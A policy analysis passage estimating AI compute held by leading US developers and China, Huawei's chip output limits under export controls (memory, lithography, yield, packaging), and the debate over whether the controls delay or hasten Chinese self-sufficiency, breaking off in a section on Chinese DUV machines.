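OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so ownership data lists their compute under Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers use, regardless of who owns it. It relies on the developers' own figures for electrical power use where they disclose them, and otherwise on financial filings, analysts' estimates and studies of large data centres.

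| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimates for OpenAI are the best supported because, of the five, only OpenAI has published its power capacity over several years (about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025). The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain because nobody outside the parent companies knows how they divide their chips between their AI labs and other uses.

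The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI equates 660,000 H100e with roughly 3% of the world's stock at the same date, which puts the whole stock near 22 million. The five leading American developers were therefore using little more than a quarter of it:

6.1 ÷ 22 ≈ 28%

The American share by use must be much higher than this figure. Google and Meta run large models to choose advertisements and videos, cloud companies rent chips to thousands of other businesses, and Epoch AI can't say which of these activities takes the most compute. But the figure shows that a national total is only loosely connected to work on the most advanced models, since America could add many chips without its leading developers getting most of them.

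There is no comparable dataset for Chinese developers. The missing data is on how much compute they use remotely, and estimates vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The high end is close to the most that cloud companies could have left after serving American laboratories, and the low end is more likely, according to the post, if press reports are accurate. Renting 670,000 H100e would move about 3% of the world's compute from other owners to Chinese users, while renting 9 million would contradict most of what people believe about the gap.

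No dataset measures US legal reach either, but its bounds are easy to estimate. The US government has full authority over the 72% of compute on American soil. Counting every chip that was subject to US export rules when it was sold raises the share above 90%, because only about 10% of compute has ended up in China and only part of that is Chinese-designed chips. The government can't enforce much of this wider authority in practice. For example, a smuggled H100 in Shenzhen is still subject to US law, but US officials can't inspect it.

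### Why the figures for China run from 5% to 18%

Most of the disagreement about China's share comes from counting different things.

| Chinese share | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Chips that Chinese companies bought legally or that Huawei made for them | End of 2025 |
| About 8% | The same, plus a middle estimate of smuggled chips | End of 2025 |
| About 10% | Compute that has ended up in China since 2022, by customs records and domestic production | October 2026 |
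| About 12% | Compute available to Chinese companies, including smuggled and rented chips | Compared with the stock at the end of 2025 |
| 15% | Performance of known AI supercomputers | Early 2025 |
| About 18% | Number of chips, whatever their speed | October 2026 |

The 8% figure for China includes about three percentage points for smuggled chips. Nvidia sold these chips, so the world total already counts them under other owners, and reassigning them to China raises its share without changing the total. The range around the smuggling estimate is wide, and at its upper end smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

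The 12% comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates China's compute at about 2.7 million H100e by adding up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and access to Western clouds. That is about 12% of a world stock of 22 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China's AI services would need and got 2.8 million. The agreement adds only limited support, because the second analyst already knew the first result and described the demand-based method as the less precise of the two. ChinaTalk also found the supply estimate so variable that it called for cloud companies to identify their customers, partly so that the US government could learn how much compute China uses.

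The estimates are fairly consistent once these differences are taken into account. China probably has between 8% and 10% of the world's AI compute on its own territory, and its companies can use a few percentage points more. The low estimate of 5% reasonably measures China's legal purchases and domestic production, but not all the compute it has. Supporters and critics of the controls can each find a number that suits them, because comparing the five American companies' 71% with China's 5% gives a ratio of 14 to 1, while the customs estimate gives about 7 to 1.

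### Arithmetic speed, memory and inference

All of these shares except the one based on chip counts depend on arithmetic speed. The export controls limit arithmetic speed more tightly than memory bandwidth, so measures based on it will tend to show China at its weakest.

The reported count of chips gives an idea of how much. If China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the compute, the average chip in China does about half as much arithmetic as the average chip elsewhere:

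(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.51

Memory bandwidth varies less from chip to chip than arithmetic speed does. Nvidia's H20 has low arithmetic speed, but its memory bandwidth is 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The newer B200, which China can't legally buy, has about 8. The table compares 100,000 of each chip.

| | By arithmetic speed | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H20s | 15,000 H100s | 119,000 H100s |
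| 100,000 B200s | 227,000 H100s | 239,000 H100s |
| B200s ÷ H20s | 15 | 2 |

China's stock includes many other chips, so the national gap would shrink by much less than this. We can estimate a rough limit by assuming that the average chip in China has as much bandwidth as the average chip elsewhere. China's share by bandwidth would then equal its share by number, 18%, and the American share by location would fall to about 66%. The American lead would be a little under 4 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. This assumption is probably generous to China, because American companies have bought so many B200s and similar chips, but America would still have a comfortable majority under it.

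Inference, the work of running a finished model, depends on more than bandwidth, because the chips that share a large model must also exchange results quickly. On Li's chosen index, which also counts these links, world capacity grew nearly twice as much in a year as it did on arithmetic speed alone. The newest systems must therefore have improved more in memory and links than in arithmetic speed. The United States has bought most of these systems and China has largely had to go without them, so the index could show a wider gap between the two countries than arithmetic speed does, even though bandwidth alone shows a narrower one. Li's result covers only the world as a whole. Splitting it by country would require a breakdown of China's stock by chip model, including smuggled chips, and that is the part of the record with the largest errors.

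## How many AI chips China can make by 2030

China can add compute by importing chips, renting them abroad or making its own. So far, even its own chips have depended on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. US rules now bar both, so if the controls hold, China's output will depend on what its own factories can do at each step of production.

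### Lithography and yield

SMIC makes most of China's advanced logic chips and has to use DUV machines. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. TSMC will probably keep that twofold density advantage until 2030, since Chinese EUV machines are unlikely before then.

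The controls do much less to stop SMIC from making more of the chips it already makes. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that ASML could still sell China a DUV scanner, the NXT:1980, that is good enough for 7-nanometre-class chips. (Nvidia last used that generation in 2020, for its A100.) They also found that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls six months late or never, which gives Chinese companies time to stockpile tools.

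SMIC's bigger difficulty is yield, the fraction of chips that work. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. If *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die, a simple model gives:

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

Epoch AI uses a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip as an example. If 70% of those chips work, *D* is about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies the same defect rate to larger dies on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, ignoring the waste at the edges.

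| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 | 70% | 361 |
| Ascend 950 (two per processor) | about 400 | 35% | 62 |
| Ascend 910C (two per processor) | about 665 | 18% | 19 |
| Near the size limit for lithography | 800 | 12% | 11 |

The 70% is an assumption, and chipmakers can salvage some flawed dies by switching off the damaged part, so real losses are probably smaller. But the table helps to explain why Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, is slower than the 910C it replaces. At these yields, a wafer gives about 31 Ascend 950 processors but only nine 910Cs, so the weaker chip provides more than twice as much compute per wafer. The 910C's larger die was less of a problem while TSMC was making it. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls.

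Memory, rather than logic, now limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can make. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At the yield in the table, a third of the 2026 capacity would be enough for more than seven million Ascend 950s a year. Huawei will make far fewer because it can't get enough memory for that many.

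### Memory

HBM consists of ordinary memory dies stacked and joined by vertical wires. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Between those dates, Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to China. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies accumulated 13 million stacks in total, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

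The main replacement is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which has about 10% of the world market for ordinary memory but has only begun to make HBM. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (October 2026) reported that the company would start limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation, within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At 25%, CXMT has to make nearly three times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of usable ones. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT's decision to go ahead with such low yields is good evidence that China is very short of this memory. Huawei and three other Chinese designers had already raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

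CXMT still has ways to expand. Patel and colleagues noted in September 2025 that the US government had not put it on the Entity List, which would have required suppliers to get a licence to sell it most American goods. The company had also bought years' worth of tools in advance, and Japanese suppliers could still sell it leading equipment for making the vertical wires. It can't buy the newest stacking machines, but it can use older ones that run more slowly. These gaps matter because CXMT already makes ordinary memory on a large scale, and the controls mostly affect how quickly it can convert those production lines to HBM.

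### Packaging

China is relatively strong in packaging. Chip companies have outsourced this work to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades, and Epoch AI finds that export controls don't cover most machines for bonding, aligning and cutting dies. The controls cover some tools for etching and filling vertical wires, but Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell etching machines that its American competitor Lam Research cannot.

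Huawei will need that strength. The roadmap that Epoch AI analysed has performance doubling in each of the next two generations, a fourfold gain by 2028, while SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density:

4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3

So most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Each added die or memory stack can fail during assembly, and a failed package wastes all its good parts. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies vertically, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030.

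### Networking

Huawei's answer to weaker chips is to connect more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs so tightly that they can work almost as one machine, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, rate the 910C at 0.76 H100e and Nvidia's Blackwell chips at about 2.5, so the Huawei system has more raw compute:

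384 × 0.76 ≈ 292 H100e, against 72 × 2.5 = 180 H100e

Huawei planned to ship a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, in late 2026. It connects 8,192 chips, with the computing power of roughly 4,100 H100e. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't provide that for thousands of chips, so it connects them in layers: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system. Data between distant chips shares links with other traffic and may be delayed.

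How much the weakness of individual chips matters depends on the AI model. Many current models are divided into "experts", only a few of which process each piece of text. A large system can compensate for weaker chips by spreading the experts across many of them, if the software keeps most of the data traffic local. Huawei has not published the measurements that outsiders would need to judge how well this works.

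The ban on using TSMC should also limit Huawei's networking, because large systems need advanced switch chips. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei was still getting these chips from TSMC through shell companies in 2025. If better enforcement stopped this, SMIC would have to make the switch chips, leaving it less capacity for Ascend dies.

### Software

Software determines how much of a chip's rated speed a developer can use. Huawei's programming platform, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, it never completed a training run on them, and it went back to Nvidia.

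Export controls can't stop Huawei from improving its software, and they probably speed up that work. Developers who can't buy enough Nvidia chips have to make Ascend chips work, and each bug they report helps the next user. Nvidia built much of its own advantage this way. Chinese developers also tend to publish their models, which may make them more willing than American companies to share technical details with a chip supplier.

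### Epoch AI's model of Huawei and Nvidia

In September 2026 Epoch AI put these limits together in a model of how much compute Huawei and Nvidia produce. Its middle estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei chips and 5.9 million Nvidia chips. The gap in compute is much wider, because the average Nvidia chip is nearly seven times as powerful:

| 2026 output | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
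| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |
| Nvidia ÷ Huawei | 3.9 | 6.6 | 26 |

Huawei's output is therefore slightly less than 4% of Nvidia's, and even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals it reaches only 6%.

Epoch AI estimated the number of Huawei chips from the supply of memory, with a separate estimate for each source. The compute column below is approximate and assumes 0.76 H100e for each 910C and 0.5 for each 950 of either version.

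| Chip | Memory | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory instead of HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than 40% of Huawei's compute in 2026 thus depends on foreign HBM, most of which it can't count on getting again. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. The figure for Chinese HBM is also uncertain. It may be a little high, given the CXMT yields Reuters reported a month later, unless CXMT was already making an older type of HBM in large quantities.

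For later years, Epoch AI calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will process 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM at first and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it. XMC, a smaller memory maker, adds a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. A wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

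On these assumptions, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's rises from 23 million to nearly 100 million, so Huawei's output grows from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to 1%. The uncertainty is large, but Nvidia's output stays more than 20 times Huawei's across the whole range.

That 1% excludes Huawei's 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. CXMT could probably supply the 950PR's memory, and if it did, Huawei would make about 500,000 H100e with Chinese memory in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output.

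### Why memory is the first limit and weak chips the next

Epoch AI splits the gap in HBM-based output into two factors, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the compute it gets from each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 99

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei, which accounts for most of the gap in compute between them. By 2028 that ratio falls to 11, because the Chinese memory maker CXMT has expanded and improved its yields. But by then Nvidia has moved to much faster chips and gets about nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte, so Huawei's compute output is still only about a hundredth of Nvidia's.

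Huawei could pair each gigabyte of memory with more compute, but that takes more logic per chip, and SMIC's wafer supply might become the limit. The figures for 2028 also depend on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which is not yet on sale. Reports of its memory range from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte per chip, and Epoch AI uses 256 gigabytes. If Nvidia chose more than that, it could make fewer chips from the same memory supply, and the gap would probably narrow.

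The gap in memory bandwidth is 71-fold in 2026 and 32-fold in 2028, so Huawei's H100e total somewhat overstates how far behind it is in running trained models.

### An optimistic case for 2030

In a rough calculation for 2030 that is deliberately generous to China, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month at the end of that year, well above the 1.4 million in some forecasts, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Under these assumptions, Huawei would produce about 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030.

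The result also relies on the Ascend 980, a chip for which Huawei has published no specifications. Epoch AI assumes that it will continue the pattern of doubling performance with each generation and will carry 384 gigabytes of HBM. Scaling the result down to 1.4 million wafers gives roughly 8 to 13 million H100e, if nothing else changes.

Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2030 is more than ten times Huawei's output in 2026, and the high end approaches the 22 million H100e that the whole world had at the end of 2025. But that 2030 output would still be only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible.

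### Earlier estimates

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reached similar percentages in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper that argued against letting Nvidia sell the H200 to China. In his middle scenario, Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. His high scenario doubled each number. Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's fell from under 3% to 1% in the middle scenario and from 5% to 2% in the high one.

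Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, the same number as in McGuire's high scenario, which used assumptions McGuire called very aggressive. Epoch AI's figure for 2026, 1.5 million, is halfway between McGuire's middle and high scenarios, so the middle scenario probably had too few chips. McGuire's conclusion still holds because Nvidia's chips are so much more powerful that even twice as many Huawei chips would equal only a few per cent of Nvidia's compute.

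In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They concluded that Huawei could not make even 1 million chips that year without more foreign HBM. They thought China could build over 5 million if it had enough HBM for all the logic dies it could make.

If Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is right, Patel and colleagues were close on how many chips Chinese HBM could supply but far too low on the total. Part of the difference comes from stockpiled and smuggled memory, and the rest comes from the 950PR, a Huawei chip with slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered such chips but dismissed them as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. Huawei is now making an estimated 750,000 of them. The forecast went wrong within a year because Huawei changed a design, which is a reason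 to be cautious about forecasts for 2030.

The three estimates are also not fully independent. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for memory wafers, and McGuire drew partly on SemiAnalysis too. An error in SemiAnalysis's figures could affect all three.

### What the models leave out or may underrate

Huawei competes with other Chinese designers of AI chips, including Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba. Epoch AI assumes in one calculation that Huawei accounts for about 80% of domestic compute, which implies that all Chinese designers would make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. Counting other designers also raises the American total. McGuire calculated that Cambricon's sales target of 300,000 chips would add 12% to Huawei's 2025 output in the high scenario, while Google's chips would add 34% to Nvidia's. Chinese designers also compete for the same scarce HBM, so if Cambricon makes more chips, Huawei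 may make fewer.

Liao argues in *Huawei's Interconnect Bet* that the performance of a single chip matters less than how well Huawei can organise many chips into one system. This may well be true for a developer deciding whether to train a model on Ascend chips. It matters less for national totals, because better links can help a chip reach its rated speed but can't raise that speed. Even if all of 2026's 1.5 million chips were suitable, they would fill no more than 183 SuperPoDs.

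Chips without HBM look like the most serious omission from the long-range forecasts. Huawei's 950PR, which has no HBM, has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth. It suits processing the user's prompt, the first stage of running a model, because that stage takes a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap to 2029 that the company would keep making chips without HBM. But in September 2026 Huawei announced two versions of its next chip, a 960DT for early 2027 and a 960PR for the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If "PR" means the same as it did for the 950, the 960PR may also lack HBM, and Huawei's output could be well above the scenario based on Chinese HBM alone.

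Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the same announcement moved the training version forward by three quarters, although Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) use the new roadmap to put the planned gain over two generations at sevenfold instead of fourfold, but they still expect Huawei to be about four years behind Nvidia in 2030. Some of the extra gain comes from faster low-precision arithmetic, so it may show up only partly in H100e, which are based on 8-bit operations.

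Better software could matter more to the chips' users than any of this. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, although its rated performance is 76% of the H100's. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If the claim is true, DeepSeek's failure with R2 no longer reflects what Chinese chips can do. But doubling the useful work from every Ascend chip would still leave Nvidia with a 13-fold advantage in 2026, down from 26-fold.

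Recent orders suggest that Huawei could sell many more chips than it can make. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there. That is about 81,000 H100e, and half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek plans to use them only to run models, and the timing depends on Huawei's production. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first data centre built on the 950DT cost about $150 million and began operating in November 2026. At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, the whole budget would have bought 7,500 chips, or less than 4,000 H100e.

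### What Huawei has built at Horinger

Huawei's Horinger campus offers a partial check on the production estimates. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on its buildings, then calculated how much heat each building could shed and therefore how much power its chips could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and moving fans and other signs suggested that three were running by August 2026. Cottier and Bye assumed that each building held the mix of Ascend chips that Huawei had been selling four months before the building opened. They estimated about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

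One campus would then hold 11% of the roughly 907,000 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for one of the largest AI sites in China. But the images are evidence only of the campus's power, about 170 megawatts, and of when each building opened. Epoch AI took the types of chip from its own sales estimates, so Horinger can't fully confirm those estimates. The search for similar sites is more useful, because if Huawei were making several times as many chips as Epoch AI thinks, there should be more campuses like this one. Cottier and Bye found only two in China's main data-centre regions that were likely to match or slightly exceed it, though they could have missed chips spread over many smaller sites.

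Horinger grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the fourth building will bring it to 104,000 by the end of 2026. Only one more building was under construction in August. It should open in early 2028 with Ascend 950DTs and raise the total to 141,000 H100e, about an eighth of what SpaceX's Colossus 2 already had in late 2026.

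## Whether the controls delay or hasten Chinese self-sufficiency after 2030

Until 2030, China's output of AI chips will depend mainly on machines and memory that other countries refuse to sell it. After that, it will depend more on whether Chinese companies can make their own. Critics believe the export controls speed up this work, giving America a few years' lead but a stronger rival afterward. Supporters answer that China would have tried anyway, and that the controls make the work slower and more expensive.

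### The argument that the controls defeat themselves

Critics argue that if Nvidia can't sell in China, Chinese chipmakers get the home market to themselves. Their sales would pay for research and give them practice in making chips, which would bring their chips closer to American ones. Meanwhile, American companies would lose sales that fund their own research.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of the view that controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, he warned that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected market in which to build its scale, technology and standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," Huang said, as quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The comparison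 with 5G is loose, because America had no large maker of 5G network equipment to protect or restrain.

ITIF, a Washington think tank that takes corporate donations, calls the chip controls counterproductive because they give Chinese companies more customers and a stronger reason to replace American suppliers. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the controls have cost chip and tool companies hundreds of billions of dollars. He expects the damage to their research budgets to last a decade, while Huawei rebuilds the whole Chinese supply chain.

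Several of these people have money at stake. Huang runs Nvidia, which lost the sales. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Warren accused him of boosting Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Triolo's firm advises companies that do business in China. On the other side, Dario Amodei opposes American sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and he runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers.

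Huang and the supporters of controls also agree on more than the hearings suggested. Huang told senators in written testimony (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. That leaves a narrower dispute over whether to sell China chips that are a generation or two old.

### Who gets the Chinese market

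Huang has said that Nvidia once had about 95% of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips, and in October 2025 he put its share at zero. The 95% is Nvidia's own figure, but few people dispute that its share collapsed. Licensed sales of the H200 have done very little to restore it. EconoTimes reports that they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026.

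The controls are only part of the reason China is pursuing self-sufficiency in chips. The Chinese government set up national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, both before the first controls on AI chips. In 2025, Chinese regulators banned purchases of two weakened Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's accounts for 2026 show that Chinese restrictions prevented it from selling every H200 for which it had an American licence, and it took a charge of $0.4 billion. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) predicts that the government will keep creating demand for Huawei whatever Washington allows, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure.

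This reply is strong, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. If Huang's figure is right, Nvidia still had nearly the whole market despite years of state funding, because Chinese companies preferred its chips. They began buying Huawei's in large numbers only when they couldn't be sure of getting Nvidia's. The state's effort also grew after the controls. Its third fund, in 2024, was worth 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two combined. The controls therefore probably gave Huawei its home market earlier than state policy alone would have.

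It is less clear that renewed sales would take the market away again. IFP suggests two other explanations for China's bans on Nvidia chips. Regulators may want buyers to use up Huawei's supply first, or they may be holding out for better American chips. In either case they would allow only as many Nvidia sales as suited them, and Huawei would keep its guaranteed customers.

### Whether sales turn into better chips

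Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. More demand can raise the price of an Ascend chip, but it cannot get SMIC an EUV machine or quickly improve CXMT's memory yields. IFP makes this point in response to the claim that selling American chips to China would slow Huawei down. If a shortage of tools and memory already limits Huawei's output, losing some customers won't reduce it much.

Some of the evidence for rapid Chinese learning also looks weaker now. In 2025, ITIF cited the Ascend 910C as proof that the controls had pushed Huawei to catch up, and reported that analysts expected the chip to match the H100 at 60% to 70% of the cost. But its logic dies and memory were foreign, so it was evidence of good Chinese design and poor enforcement, not of Chinese manufacturing.

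Over a longer period, the critics have a better case. Huawei can't buy ASML's best machines at any price, but it can spend its profits on companies trying to copy them. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei is funding Chinese lithography suppliers and pushing their tools into SMIC's factories. The argument that demand can't buy tools is therefore good for 2028 but much weaker for 2038, because it holds only until Chinese tools work.

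### What American companies lose

ITIF argues that the American market is too small to pay for each new generation of chips, and notes that Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion from the H20 restrictions alone. In May 2025 Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

Nvidia has had plenty of other customers, however. China accounted for about 26% of its revenue before the 2022 controls, but IFP still projected $155 billion of data-centre chip revenue for the year to January 2026. A chip made for China uses the same scarce memory, wafers and packaging as one made for an American buyer. As long as those are in short supply, Nvidia can replace lost Chinese sales with sales to other buyers. If the AI boom ended and Nvidia had chips left over, the lost Chinese sales would matter much more.

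The argument about lost revenue fits toolmakers better. According to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's net revenue, and an order from China for an older DUV scanner doesn't obviously displace an order from TSMC. Yet ITIF, one of the most forceful critics of the chip controls, supports controls on the most advanced chipmaking tools, arguing, "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish."

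### How delay and haste could both be true

Suppose the controls have cut China's domestic chip output in 2026 to a tenth of what it would otherwise have been, but the protected market makes that output grow by 60% a year instead of 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show what the critics need. Output with the controls would catch up with output without them after:

ln 10 ÷ ln(1.6 ÷ 1.4) ≈ 17 years

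The controls would hold China's output down until 2043 and raise it after that. If the protected market pushed growth to 80% a year, that change would come in about nine years, in 2035. A small boost to Chinese effort therefore isn't enough to make the controls self-defeating within any period that officials plan for. The boost would have to be large and last for many years, which is possible only if China gets past the limits on its factories. Its three main routes are its own EUV machines, its own DUV machines, and chips that stack one layer of logic on another.

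### A Chinese EUV machine

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government aimed to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described the machine as a prototype that had made no chips. In October, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

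Producing EUV light is hard, especially in the amount chipmaking requires. ASML's machines create it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Ordinary lenses absorb EUV light, so a series of mirrors carries it to the wafer, and each mirror loses about a third of the light that reaches it. If the source is weak, so little light reaches the wafer that exposing it takes far too long.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source and claimed that 90% of it was Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. ASML's first machine for high-volume factories exposed about 125 wafers an hour with a source of roughly 250 watts. With everything else equal, a 15-watt source would manage:

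125 × 15 ÷ 250 = 7.5 wafers an hour

ASML's light-source supplier had reached about ten watts in 2011 and demonstrated 250 watts in 2017. A Chinese company that improved at the same pace would reach 250 watts in about 2032, and would still need the rest of the EUV machine. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, also doubts Chinese claims of a breakthrough.

The most careful public forecast is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). It defines success as large-scale commercial production with Chinese machines, since a few good chips in a laboratory would add almost nothing to China's compute. Using ASML's history as a guide, it puts commercial Chinese EUV in the late 2030s. A rough version of the calculation gives much the same answer. ASML shipped its first early EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers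 began commercial production with the technology 13 years later, in 2019. The same interval from the Shenzhen prototype would put Chinese commercial production in 2038.

Other forecasts sound more optimistic about China but may not conflict with this one. Low and colleagues quote Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who predicted in March 2026 that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030, but ASML's own tools were pre-commercial throughout those 13 years. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. If China needed that long to reach ASML's 2024 position, it would get there between 2034 and 2039.

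One company's history is weak evidence, and China could move faster than ASML did. Its engineers know that EUV works and roughly how, which ASML's did not in 2006, and they have generous state funding. But ASML could buy the world's best mirrors, lasers and parts. It now has about 5,100 suppliers, and an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. China must develop its own equivalents of many of those suppliers as well as the machine. It could meet its official target of 2028 without changing its total output much for another decade.

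### Chinese DUV machines and other tools

Domestic DUV machines would help China sooner, because SMIC already makes 7-nanometre-class chips with DUV machines from ASML. China needs immersion DUV machines, which put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the pattern.

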